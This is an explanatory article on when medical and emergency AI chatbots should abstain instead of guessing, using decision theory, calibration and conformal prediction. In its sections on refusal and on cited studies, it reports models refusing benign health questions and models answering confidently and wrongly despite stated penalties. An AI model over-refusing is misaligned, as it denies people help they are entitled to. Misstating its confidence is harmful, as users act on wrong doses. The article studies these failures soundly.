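# When a medical or emergency information system should withhold an answer rather than guess

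## What does it mean for an information system to abstain?

Medical and emergency information systems answer questions about a person's health or safety. They include long-established tools such as storm warning services, poison-centre databases and blood-glucose meters. More recent systems are mainly chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. Any of these systems can give a wrong answer that injures someone, so a common design principle is that they should withhold an answer rather than guess.

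A system *abstains* when it openly withholds a definite answer because its confidence in that answer is too low. A glucose meter abstains when it displays an error code instead of a reading. Machine-learning researchers study this as selective prediction, in which a classifier has a "reject option", an extra output it can return instead of a label. A chatbot has no separate output for abstaining and produces only free text, so it can word an abstention in many ways, and other responses are easily mistaken for one.

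### One question, six responses

Suppose a parent types "How much ibuprofen can I give my child?" without giving the child's age or weight. Children's doses are based on weight, with age as a rough substitute, so the question as typed has no single right answer. A system could respond in at least six ways.

| Response | Example of a reply | What the parent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | "Give 200 mg every six to eight hours." | Measure out a dose that may be right or far too large |
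| Hedged guess | "Usually about 200 mg, but every child is different, so check with a doctor." | Measure out the same dose, with a vague sense of unease |
| Abstention | "There is not enough information here for a safe dose." | Read the package leaflet or ring a pharmacist, knowing that no answer has come |
| Refusal | "This service does not discuss medication doses." | The same, but adding the child's weight will not help |
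| Clarifying question | "How old is your child, and how much does he or she weigh?" | Weigh the child, reply, and get a dose |
| Deferral | "A pharmacist on the advice line will take this question now." | Wait for the pharmacist's answer |

The first reply is a *guess* because its chance of error is higher than this use allows. The same reply, "200 mg", would be an ordinary answer if the parent had typed that the child is eight and weighs 26 kg. If the child does turn out to be eight, the reply was still a lucky guess, because the parent of a baby would have received it too.

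The hedge changes less than it seems to, because the parent still has a number and a measuring syringe and can't tell from the warning which fact would change the number. Some research nevertheless counts such a reply as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists five kinds of wording that convey abstention, including a cautious answer with a disclaimer. It treats abstention as a spectrum, with "partial abstention" somewhere in the middle. That is defensible for classifying text, but it is not much use for a dose, since the parent acts on the number and a hedged guess should therefore count as a guess. The survey does exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which it treats as failures to follow instructions. That rule would also exclude silent simplification, where a system drops the hard part of a question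 without telling the user.

To *clarify* is to ask for the missing fact before answering. This looks like the obvious choice in the ibuprofen case, because the parent can supply the fact in a minute. Users often cannot tell on their own which fact is missing. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants who used an LLM made no better decisions than those who used web searches or their own judgment, partly because they often did not know what information the model needed.

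To *defer* is to pass the question to a named person or service that will answer it. Telling a parent to "consult a doctor" does not qualify. The parent still has to find someone to answer, and may have asked a chatbot at two in the morning because no doctor was available.

Much research groups these last responses together as abstaining, so that a system either answers or abstains. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that this merges cases where another fact might settle the matter with cases where a clinician has to take over. They presented three models with 50 synthetic patient cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, and had them choose between a diagnosis, a request for one more fact, and a handover to a clinician. The prompts did not indicate whether any evidence remained hidden. In 137 of the 200 resulting states, at least two of the models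 chose differently. Even with all the evidence revealed, the Qwen model requested another fact half the time.

A clarifying question can itself be a mistake, and it does not guarantee a better answer. Qwen gave a diagnosis in about 68% of cases when it chose the extra fact itself, and in 57% when Yang and Wu supplied a random one, a gap they call inconclusive. The chosen facts did not reliably raise the rate of correct diagnoses either. The study was small and used synthetic patients, and it compared chosen with random facts on only one model. Still, a binary scheme would have recorded all of Qwen's needless questions as abstentions, and some readers would have mistaken them for caution.

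### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Researchers use a few common measures to test abstention, which an invented example can illustrate. A system receives 100 questions, of which 80 can be answered as asked and 20 cannot, for example because a parent left out the child's weight. It answers 68 of the 80 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and withholds an answer on 8. Of the other 20, it answers 8, which all count as errors, and withholds an answer on 12.

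- *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers: 68 + 4 + 8 = 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions that it answered: 4 + 8 = 12 out of 80, or 15%.
- *Over-abstention* is withholding an answer that would have been correct and useful: at most 8 out of 80 answerable questions, or 10% (at most, because some of the eight might have come out wrong).

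Yang and Wu also report a "wrong decision rate", which divides the errors by all the questions rather than only those answered. On the invented figures it is 12%, compared with a selective risk of 15%. A system can lower its wrong decision rate just by answering fewer questions. Selective risk falls only if the withheld answers are worse than average, so it is the better sign that abstention is useful. Wen and colleagues list a further measure, effective reliability, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all the questions: (68 − 12)/100, or 56%. It gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which is hard to defend when a wrong answer could recommend an overdose.

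A system usually decides which answers to withhold by giving each candidate answer a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that it is right. The system answers if the score is above a set *confidence threshold* and abstains if it is below. This method is only as reliable as the scores. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated system marks 100 answers as 90% sure, about 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of models that explain scan reports to patients, found that the models delivered most of their safety-critical errors with high confidence, so a threshold on that confidence would have let most of those errors through.

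Even well-calibrated confidence scores must also separate good answers from bad ones for a system to abstain sensibly. A system that assigns 85% confidence to every answer and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold would lead it to answer every question or none.

There is a subtler trouble with the single threshold, and the ibuprofen question shows it. "200 mg" is a perfectly ordinary dose, so a model may well produce it with high confidence. What is wrong is that the question did not determine an answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five fairly small models on answerable and unanswerable questions and found that their ordinary confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers from attempts at questions that had no answer. He then tried two thresholds, one on whether the question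 is answerable and one on whether the answer is right. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the pair let through 75% of the correct answers while meeting both of his error limits, and a single threshold let through 31%. (One of those limits allowed a wrong-answer rate of up to 50%, which no dosing tool could live with, so the result supports separating the two checks and says little about whether they are good enough for medicine.)

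### Two motives for withholding

*When silence is safer*, a review of studies of LLM abstention in healthcare, finds two main motivations for withholding an answer. Abstention is *uncertainty-driven* when the model withholds a response because its confidence is low, and *safety-driven* when it declines to provide information that could lead to harm. The second kind is better called a *refusal*, which means declining because somebody has judged the content or topic dangerous or forbidden, whether or not the system has the right answer.

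Each motive covers several kinds of cases. Uncertainty covers the missing weight, ambiguous questions (a lab value with no symptoms or reference range), false premises (a parent who believes that any fever proves a bacterial infection), questions nobody could answer (the exact day a patient will recover), and questions outside the system's field. Safety covers requests for dangerous instructions, attempts to extract them through a cover story, and ethical decisions that a user should not hand to software. The right response varies even within one motive. The system should correct a false premise, which is a kind of answer, but when the weight is missing it should ask for it.

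Wen and colleagues combine both motives in one abstention function, *r*, which uses three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is (*a*), how confident the model is in its response (*c*), and how well the query and response fit human values (*h*). If any score is 0, then *r* = 1 and the system abstains fully. If all three are 1, it answers. The designer chooses the rule for anything in between. The parent's question about an unspecified child has a low *a* and an unobjectionable *h*. A question about how much ibuprofen it takes to poison a child may have a high *a* and a high *c*, since toxicology references cover it, but a low *h*. Both can end at *r* = 1, so nobody can tell from *r* alone why the system abstained.

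A designer who confuses withholding an uncertain answer with refusing to discuss dangerous content will fix the wrong problem. Better calibration won't keep a model from giving dangerous information, because the model can be both confident and correct about a lethal dose. A content filter doesn't address uncertainty. If it blocks the word "dose", it blocks parents whether or not they included the child's exact weight. It also blocks a parent whose toddler has just swallowed the tablets, whose question looks much like one from someone planning a poisoning. A parent who sees "not enough information" knows to add some, but one who sees "this service does not discuss that" may conclude that ibuprofen for children is illicit, or learn to rephrase the question until the filter lets it through.

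This confusion also distorts evaluation, because a system that refuses harmless questions scores well if the evaluator counts every non-answer as caution. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built *Health-ORSC-Bench* partly because sharp refusal boundaries often lead models to decline benign health questions. They also measure what they call safe completion, where a model gives general guidance on a borderline query without providing anything that enables harm. The mechanisms for abstaining make the confusion easier. Most of the mechanisms in *When silence is safer* are extrinsic, meaning that an auxiliary tool outside the model decides when to abstain, and a user who sees the same polite sentence each time cannot tell which tool produced it.

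The line between abstaining and refusing is not always clear. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, advises against using LLMs at all for medication dosing, drug interactions and time-sensitive emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. A system that followed this advice would refuse the ibuprofen question because of its topic alone. But the reason for the advice is uncertainty, since the framework considers the risk of a fabricated answer unacceptable in these situations. That seems a reasonable way to handle a tool whose confidence scores nobody trusts, though it also blocks every dosing question the tool would have answered correctly.

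### The principle and what it leaves open

The best-known recent statement of the principle is "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?", which Andrea Sikora, Leo Anthony Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026. CancerConnect's *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"* summarises the case for patients. A new doctor who is unsure about a lab result should admit it, ask for help and look more closely at the chart, while many AI tools produce an answer even when the information is incomplete or conflicting. The proposed remedy is for tools to flag missing or conflicting information and questions outside their field, offer several explanations when no single one is clear, and call for human review when confidence is low. This combines abstaining, clarifying and deferring with other measures. NEJM Group's *NEJM Interview* with Abdulnour concerns undue confidence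 in clinicians as well as in AI systems.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) states that in clinical practice "abstaining is often the safest action". *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), a physician's opinion piece on KevinMD, argues that evaluators should stop scoring every non-answer as a failure and should weigh errors by their consequences, so that a harmless omission is penalized less than a potentially lethal fabrication. It uses "refusal" and "abstention" interchangeably, but the checks it proposes distinguish them, since they include whether the prompt lacked information and whether the tool identified what was missing.

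Little of this helps a designer decide how confident a system should be before it answers, because "when it is not confident" doesn't specify a threshold. If a well-calibrated system answers only when it is at least 90% confident, about one in ten of the answers just above that threshold will be wrong. That error rate is tolerable for the name of a rash cream but not for an infant's dose. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

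That comparison requires an estimate of the harm caused by not answering, and the advocates tend to assume it is small. A doctor who admits to not knowing can ask a senior colleague and return to the patient in an hour. A parent with a feverish child may have no one to ask and no time to wait, and someone asking whether to leave a building that is filling with smoke can't wait an hour. Monnerat comes closest to addressing this in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, a short commentary on the journal article, when he asks who reviews the flagged outputs and how fast.

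It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a system follows the principle or only appears to. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared physicians with LLMs as graders of clinical answers, and gave the models a label for abstaining. The two models closest to the physicians' judgments never used it. According to the study, though, a count of abstentions does not establish whether they catch the likely errors. A system that gets 15% of its answers wrong and withholds a fifth of all answers at random will abstain often, but about 15% of the answers it gives will still be wrong.

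## When is no answer better than a wrong one?

Two costs are enough to calculate a confidence threshold. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and withholding an answer costs A, all in the same units of harm. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because the harm W occurs only when the answer is wrong. Abstaining costs A either way. Answering is therefore the cheaper option when (1 − p) × W is less than A, which rearranges to

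p > 1 − A/W

Suppose a wrong dose for a child does 100 units of harm, and sending the parent to read the package leaflet does 5. The system should then answer only when it is more than 95% sure. If a bystander asks what to do for someone who has stopped breathing, and the nearest ambulance is an hour away, a wrong answer still does 100 units of harm, but no answer does 60, because the patient will probably die without help. The threshold drops to 40%, so the system should sometimes give an answer that is more likely wrong than right. At 45% confidence, for example, the expected harm is 55 from answering and 60 from not answering. When withholding an answer does at least as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and withholding is never the better choice.

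### A rule for reading cheques

C. K. Chow (1957) worked out the rule in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, for office machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. Poor printing makes some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject them. He assigned weights to a correct reading (Wc), a rejection (Wr) and a misreading (Wm), and derived the threshold (Wm − Wr)/(Wm − Wc). If Wc is zero, this becomes 1 − A/W.

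Chow also assumed that a misreading is worse than a rejection, and a rejection worse than a correct reading. That is sensible for a bank, where a clerk can presumably read the rejected cheque by eye. But it rules out the case in which A reaches W, and in an emergency the dispute may be about whether A has reached W.

Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints this paper, Chow's 1970 sequel on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and a 1972 paper by Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell that restates the later version. In that version, the designer sets a limit t on the chance of error, equal to A/W, and the system rejects any case above it. If an abstention costs 5 and a wrong answer costs 100, t is 5%. Cases right at that limit have a 5% chance of error, so tightening it slightly withholds 19 right answers for every wrong one. Those 20 abstentions cost 100 in total,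 the same as the wrong answer they prevent. The optimal policy therefore withholds some right answers, and a designer who sees none withheld should suspect that the limit is too loose.

Chow's rule is still the benchmark in this field. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, justifies a newer rejection method partly by proving that it can reproduce Chow's rule for any rejection cost.

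### Why one error cost is not enough

Using a single W assumes that all errors are equally serious. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, since a nine looks like a valid digit. His general procedure chooses the output with the lowest expected loss, counting rejection as one of the outputs. The threshold 1 − A/W is the special case where all errors are equally serious.

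An emergency needs the general version. Suppose that someone in a block of flats notices a faint smell of gas and asks whether to leave. Let q be the chance that there is a dangerous leak. The following costs are invented for illustration. Telling the person to leave costs 10 if there is no leak and nothing if there is. Telling the person to stay costs 1,000 if there is a leak and nothing if there isn't. Silence costs 300 if there is a leak and 1 if there isn't. The expected costs are

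- "Leave": 10 × (1 − q)
- "Stay": 1,000 × q
- Silence: 300 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

Giving no answer is best only when q is between 1/701 (about 0.14%) and 9/309 (about 2.9%). Below that range, the system should tell the person to stay, and above it, to leave.

A single confidence threshold would work badly here. At q = 2%, the probability of no danger is 98%, which is above a 95% threshold, so the system would answer "stay". That answer has an expected loss of 20, compared with 9.8 for "leave" and about 7 for giving no answer.

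The figure of 300 depends on what people do when nobody advises them. It would be right if three in ten stayed during a leak, while the other seven left because they noticed the smell getting stronger or heard a neighbour's alarm. The figure of 1 would be right if one in ten left when there was no leak. If people had no other source of information, and nine in ten stayed whether or not there was a leak, the figure for silence during a leak would rise to 900. The table compares the two cases.

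| Chance of danger (q) | "Leave" | "Stay" | Silence, with other sources | Silence, with no other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 1% | 9.90 | 10.00 | 3.99 | 9.99 |
| 5% | 9.50 | 50.00 | 15.95 | 45.95 |

When there is no other source, silence is never strictly the best option. The two limits meet at 1/101, or about 1%, where all three options have the same expected loss. At any other value, either "leave" or "stay" has a lower expected loss than silence.

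Silence can't beat both answers when people have no information of their own. Nine in ten stay and one in ten leaves whether or not the danger is real, so the expected loss from silence is a weighted average of the losses from "stay" and "leave", which can't be lower than both. For silence to beat both answers in this model, people left to themselves must leave more often when there is a leak than when there isn't. Silence therefore helps only if the users, or whoever they turn to next, can find out something that the system does not have.

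The argument assumes that people follow the advice and that bad advice does no later harm. If each needless evacuation on the system's advice did a further 10 units of harm through lost trust, the total harm from "leave" when there was no leak would be 20, and silence would be best again for q between about 1% and 2.1%. This is a reason to withhold an answer even when users have no other source of advice, but only within that narrow range.

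### When a precaution beats both

At q = 5%, "leave" is the option with the lowest expected harm, even though there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong. The advice is sound because it doesn't rely on a prediction that there is a leak, which would very likely be wrong. The system can state openly that it cannot tell whether there is a leak and still advise the person to leave.

Advising a precaution is often the best option available, especially when the precaution is less disruptive. Suppose that standing in the street for ten minutes would be enough, with a loss of 1 instead of 10, and that people behave as before when they get no advice. Advising the precaution is then better than silence at any risk above about 0.3%, compared with 2.9% for the full evacuation. For the same reason, a missing fact doesn't always justify withholding an answer. If a toddler has swallowed a button battery,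 the parent should go to hospital at once, and the system should say so without waiting to learn the battery's size, because the size couldn't change the advice.

Precautions for one patient can leave less care for others, though. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive-care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The model rated fewer patients as low risk than the specialists did, both among those who developed the complication and among those who did not. It therefore erred more towards over-triage, which means giving patients a higher priority than they need, and it was no better at telling the two groups apart. The study calls this trade-off context-dependent, which seems right. A ward with empty monitored beds has room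 for the extra caution, while a full one may have to move somebody else out.

### When a correct answer does harm

So far we have assumed that a correct answer does no harm. That works when a system abstains because it is uncertain, but it can't explain why a system would refuse to give an answer it knows is correct. *When silence is safer* covers both motives and proposes using decision theory to formalise abstention as a choice between actions with uncertain consequences. Chow's cheque reader is a useful comparison because his formula can accommodate both motives if we drop one of his assumptions.

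Let W be the harm from a wrong answer, A the harm from withholding an answer, and C the harm from a correct answer. The confidence needed to answer is then (W − A)/(W − C). With W = 100 and A = 5, this threshold is 95% when C is zero, about 99% when C is 4, and 100% when C is 5. When C is 20, it is about 119%, so no level of confidence is enough. The system should refuse because even a correct answer would do more harm than no answer. Chow's ordering of the weights rules this case out, since a bank is never worse off for reading a cheque correctly.

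Uncertainty lowers p in this formula, and danger raises C. Evidence about who is asking can lower C. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask how much ibuprofen would poison a child intends to poison one, and that a correct answer to that person does 1,000 units of harm. Averaged over everyone who asks, C is about 1. If most of the others are parents whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets, A might be 60, and the threshold is about 40%. With these invented numbers, refusing everyone does far more harm than it prevents. The numbers would be different if the answer were harder to find elsewhere and could kill many people at once.

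The abstention function of Wen and colleagues uses three scores, none of which measures the harm that withholding an answer can do. A designer has to account for that harm in the rule that combines the scores, where it is easy to leave out.

### Can anyone know these numbers?

One objection is that withholding an answer harms some users more than others. A parent who lives above a pharmacy loses little when the system abstains, but one on a remote farm at night may lose a great deal. This difference is easy to model mathematically. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a standard framework in which the cost of rejection (declining to predict) is a function of the case, c(x), instead of a constant. In practice, however, the system may not know which kind of user it has.

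Suppose that withholding an answer causes 5 units of harm for half the users (A = 5) and 60 for the other half (A = 60), that a wrong answer causes 100 (W = 100), and that the system is 80% sure of its answer. Answering causes an expected harm of 20, and abstaining causes 32.5 on average, so a system that can't tell the two groups apart should answer. But users who can easily reach a pharmacist would be better off without an answer, because their expected harm would be 5 instead of 20. A system that first asks "Can you reach a pharmacist now?" can abstain for them and answer the others, which lowers the average harm to 12.5. The question is worth asking if the delay adds less than 7.5 units of harm. The system should therefore find out the relevant circumstance where possible. Where it can't, any single threshold will be wrong for some users.

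The system can only estimate p, but uncertainty about p doesn't by itself call for an extra safety margin. If a system's chance of being right is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, the expected loss from answering is the same as at 95%. Overconfidence is a problem, though, because a system that reports 96% but is right 85% of the time will clear a 95% threshold and answer at an expected loss of 15, when the loss from withholding the answer would have been 5.

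This kind of overconfidence is also easy to produce. In a 1972 experiment in Agrawala's collection, Donald Foley generated ten examples of each of two classes, with 28 measurements per example. He drew both classes from the same distribution, so no boundary could do better than chance on new examples, yet he found a straight boundary that separated the original examples perfectly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the gas example, "stay" would then need more confidence than "leave", which already makes sense because a wrong "stay" does more harm.

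The estimate of p only has to be accurate enough to show whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%, since the system answers in both cases. A designer can therefore concentrate on checking cases near the threshold. How well a system can estimate p at all is a separate and harder question.

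A more philosophical objection is that the harms may not be measurable on the same scale. The gas example treats a hundred needless evacuations as exactly as bad as leaving one person in a real leak, because 100 × 10 = 1,000. Many people would refuse to make that comparison. The usual reply is that only the ratio between the harms matters, and that anyone who sets a threshold has chosen a ratio, knowingly or not. A threshold of 95%, for example, treats a wrong answer as twenty times as bad as no answer.

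This reply correctly shows that a choice is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that there is a right ratio to find. People may only need to agree on a range. If everyone accepts that a wrong dose is between 20 and 200 times as bad as no answer, the threshold lies between 95% and 99.5%. The system should then abstain below 95% and answer above 99.5%, and people need to argue only about the cases in between. Decision-curve analysis similarly plots a tool's net benefit over a range of risk thresholds, so that readers can use the threshold that fits their values. In the *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction* study, the curves for the model and the clinicians largely overlapped at low to moderate thresholds, so a choice between them would not have depended much on the exact weights in that range. The analysis was exploratory and had no external validation.

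### Who sets the costs?

Chow treated the weights for errors and rejections as "given in advance". He could do so because a bank that installs a cheque reader plausibly pays for both, and so has a reason to weigh them fairly.

The operator of a medical chatbot may be sued over a wrong dose, but a parent who got no answer rarely has anyone to sue. If the operator therefore gives silence a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 100, its threshold is 99%, meaning the chatbot answers only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. If silence should have a weight of 30 because of the harm to the parent, the right threshold is 70%, and the chatbot withholds every answer between 70% and 99% even though the parent would be better off with it. An operator that treats silence as harmless gets a threshold of 100%, so its chatbot should never give an uncertain answer. But operators may also be too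 willing to answer, because a company that fears losing users to a competitor whose chatbot answers more often has a commercial reason to underestimate the harm of wrong answers.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method for designers who don't know how harmful each kind of error is, in which they set limits on the rejection rates instead. A hospital can more easily say how many questions its staff could review in a day than put a number on the harm of an overdose. But a limit on abstentions still implies a judgement about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Chow's 1957 paper also derived the system with the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. It has the same form as the system that minimises harm, and a constant in it reflects how bad an error is relative to an abstention. If a hospital allows its system to abstain on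 20% of questions, and the least doubtful answer among those has a 12% chance of being wrong, the hospital has in effect treated a wrong answer as about eight times as bad as no answer, and someone should check whether it agrees with that ratio.

Users have a good claim to judge how bad a wrong answer or no answer would be, since they live with the results. But a frightened parent at two in the morning is badly placed to weigh the harm of an overdose, and the child would be the one to suffer it. Clinicians and regulators see many more cases and know what overdoses do, but they don't know whether a particular parent has a pharmacy nearby. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a clinical body to set W for each type of error, for the system to estimate A from what the user says about the alternatives, and for the operator to publish the resulting thresholds so that outsiders can object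 to them. This wouldn't settle the disagreement about values, but it would prevent the operator, which has the most to lose in court, from settling it alone.

Writing agreed weights into a language model's instructions doesn't seem to be enough to make the model apply them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that it had a negligible effect on whether models answered or abstained. Their stated confidence didn't change significantly either. At high penalties the models kept answering, and lost far more than they would have under the best policy based on their stated confidence, which the researchers worked out afterwards. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models failed to act on. For now, a designer who wants a 95% threshold should have separate software compare the stated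 confidence with it, and check on real questions that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

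## Can a system tell when it does not know?

To apply a confidence threshold, a system must estimate p, the probability that its answer is right, from something it can measure. The usual measures are the probability the model gave to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, and the judgment of a separate checker. Each provides some information but misses certain errors almost completely. Another approach allows an answer only when the system has found evidence for it, without estimating p.

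### The probability of the answer's words

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "200 mg" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of about 0.68. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them as a signal takes almost no extra computation, though not every provider discloses them.

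The probability a language model assigns to an answer measures how likely the wording is. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, even if its content is correct. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty for length, but the model still splits its probability between "200 mg" and "200 milligrams", which are the same dose.

Models also tend to assign far too high a probability to their answers. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Designers choose the constant by testing the model on questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, needed a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o on factual questions with four options. If the model gave one option 97% and the others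 1% each, dividing by 4.1 would lower the 97% to about 50%. DeepSeek's model needed a constant of 29.3. The correction makes the probabilities more realistic, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

### Confidence stated in words

A designer can also ask the model how sure it is, which is possible even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues showed four models their own answers and had them pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They compared this stated confidence with the corrected token probabilities using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The token probabilities scored between 63% and 75%, depending on the model, and stated confidence scored between 53% and 60%.

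Stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with an average gap of 16 to 27 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. That part was easy to repair. When the researchers mapped each class to the accuracy they had observed for it on other questions, the gap shrank to about 3 points or less. The AUROC stayed where it was, so the repaired scores still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. (These were trivia questions, and the models had to answer at once without writing out any reasoning, so the figures may be worse than those for a newer model with time to work.)

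### Asking more than once

Another method is to run the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording doesn't work well, because a model can phrase the same dose in different ways. *Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

Suppose ten replies all use different words, but seven mean 200 mg, two mean 100 mg and one means 400 mg. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is the sum of −share × log₂(share) over the groups, or about 1.2 bits. Without the grouping, the entropy would be 3.3 bits, the same as for ten different doses. If all ten replies meant 200 mg, the semantic entropy would be zero. The system abstains when the semantic entropy is above a chosen limit.

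The grouping step usually relies on a language model too, and its mistakes can be serious. It might group "15 mg" with "15 mg per kilogram" because they look almost identical, but for a 20 kg child the second means 300 mg. Ten runs also take about ten times as much computation as one.

The bigger limitation is that repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the ibuprofen question omits the child's weight, the model may well answer "200 mg" ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

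### A separate checker

A checker is another program that estimates whether an answer is right, using the question, the answer or the model's internal activity. It can be as simple as a rule that blocks any single dose of ibuprofen above 10 mg per kilogram. This rule catches a tenfold overdose, but not a wrong dose that results from a parent mistyping the child's weight. A second language model can check more kinds of answer, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes if both learned from much the same text. A classifier trained on past right and wrong answers avoids some of these mistakes, as long as the new questions resemble the ones it learned from.

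### What conformal prediction guarantees

Each of these signals produces a score, but someone still has to choose a cut-off. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set it, and comes with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread.

Suppose a poison centre has a system that identifies tablets from a description by giving a probability to each product on a fixed list. The staff collect 99 past cases in which they later confirmed what the tablet was. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the system gave the true tablet. With an error allowance of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.

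When a new tablet comes in, the system keeps every product whose score is 0.85 or less, meaning every product with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives 70% to a vitamin, 20% to a painkiller and 10% to a heart drug, two products survive and the system abstains. If it gives 88% to the vitamin and 12% to the heart drug, only the vitamin survives, and the system answers. (It should also abstain if nothing survives.)

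The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case is like the old ones, the score of its true tablet is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The scores at 90 of those ranks are at or below the cut-off. So the surviving set contains the true tablet at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model leaves more products in the set.

The 90% rate is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as over new ones. A cut-off based on 99 past cases gives a true rate between 87% and 93% about two times in three, so a centre can fall below 90% by chance, even if it made no mistake.

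The method does not guarantee that 90% of the system's definite answers are right. Suppose the set contains the true tablet in 900 of 1,000 new cases. In 400 cases, several products remain in the set, and the true one is always among them. In the other 600, only one product remains, and it is the true one in 500. The system therefore gets 100 of its 600 definite answers wrong, a selective risk of about 17%. If it had answered only 200 of the 1,000 cases, up to half of its answers could have been wrong under the same guarantee. A designer who wants to limit selective risk has to test for it directly, on the cases the system answers.

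The 90% is also an average, so the rate can differ between groups of patients. If a fifth of the cases involve infants, the sets could contain the truth for 95% of the adults and only 70% of the infants and still average 90%. The method as described also treats all errors alike. In the vitamin example, the system discards the possibility that a toddler has swallowed a heart drug because it has only a 12% chance, although the parent needs to hear about it.

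The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is the weakest part in practice. If a manufacturer launches a tablet that isn't on the list, no cut-off can put it in the set. A chatbot is even harder to cover because it writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

### Answering only from evidence

An evidence rule bases the decision to answer on whether the system has found support for the answer, not on how confident the model is. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule by asking five models about the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs, three times per drug, first from memory and then under the rule. For the answers under the rule, a separate pipeline searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and picked out titles and abstracts that directly linked each drug to liver injury. If it found none, the prompt told the model to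 abstain or call the risk uncertain, and not to treat missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

The pipeline found direct evidence for 9 drugs and none for the other 38.

| Model | Abstained from memory, no direct evidence | Abstained under the rule, no direct evidence | Gave a definite risk level under the rule, direct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 96.3% |
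| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 25.9% |

The column of 100% figures shows that the models followed an instruction, not that they recognised a gap in their knowledge. The pipeline had already found the gap for them. This shouldn't much disappoint a designer, since the rule is meant to take the decision away from the model. Qwen's last figure does point to a problem. When Qwen had direct evidence, it never formally abstained, but it called the risk "uncertain" about three times out of four, which may be of little more use to a doctor than no answer.

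The low rates in the first column also look worse than they are, because a model that was not given a PubMed abstract may still have learned about the drug from a textbook. Two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers that models had given from memory. One accepted the risk level in all 24. The other accepted it in 22 but also flagged three answers as too reassuring. But when working from memory, every model confidently rated as low-risk some drugs that reference databases list as harmful to the liver. The evidence rule removed all of these answers for four models and all but one for the fifth.

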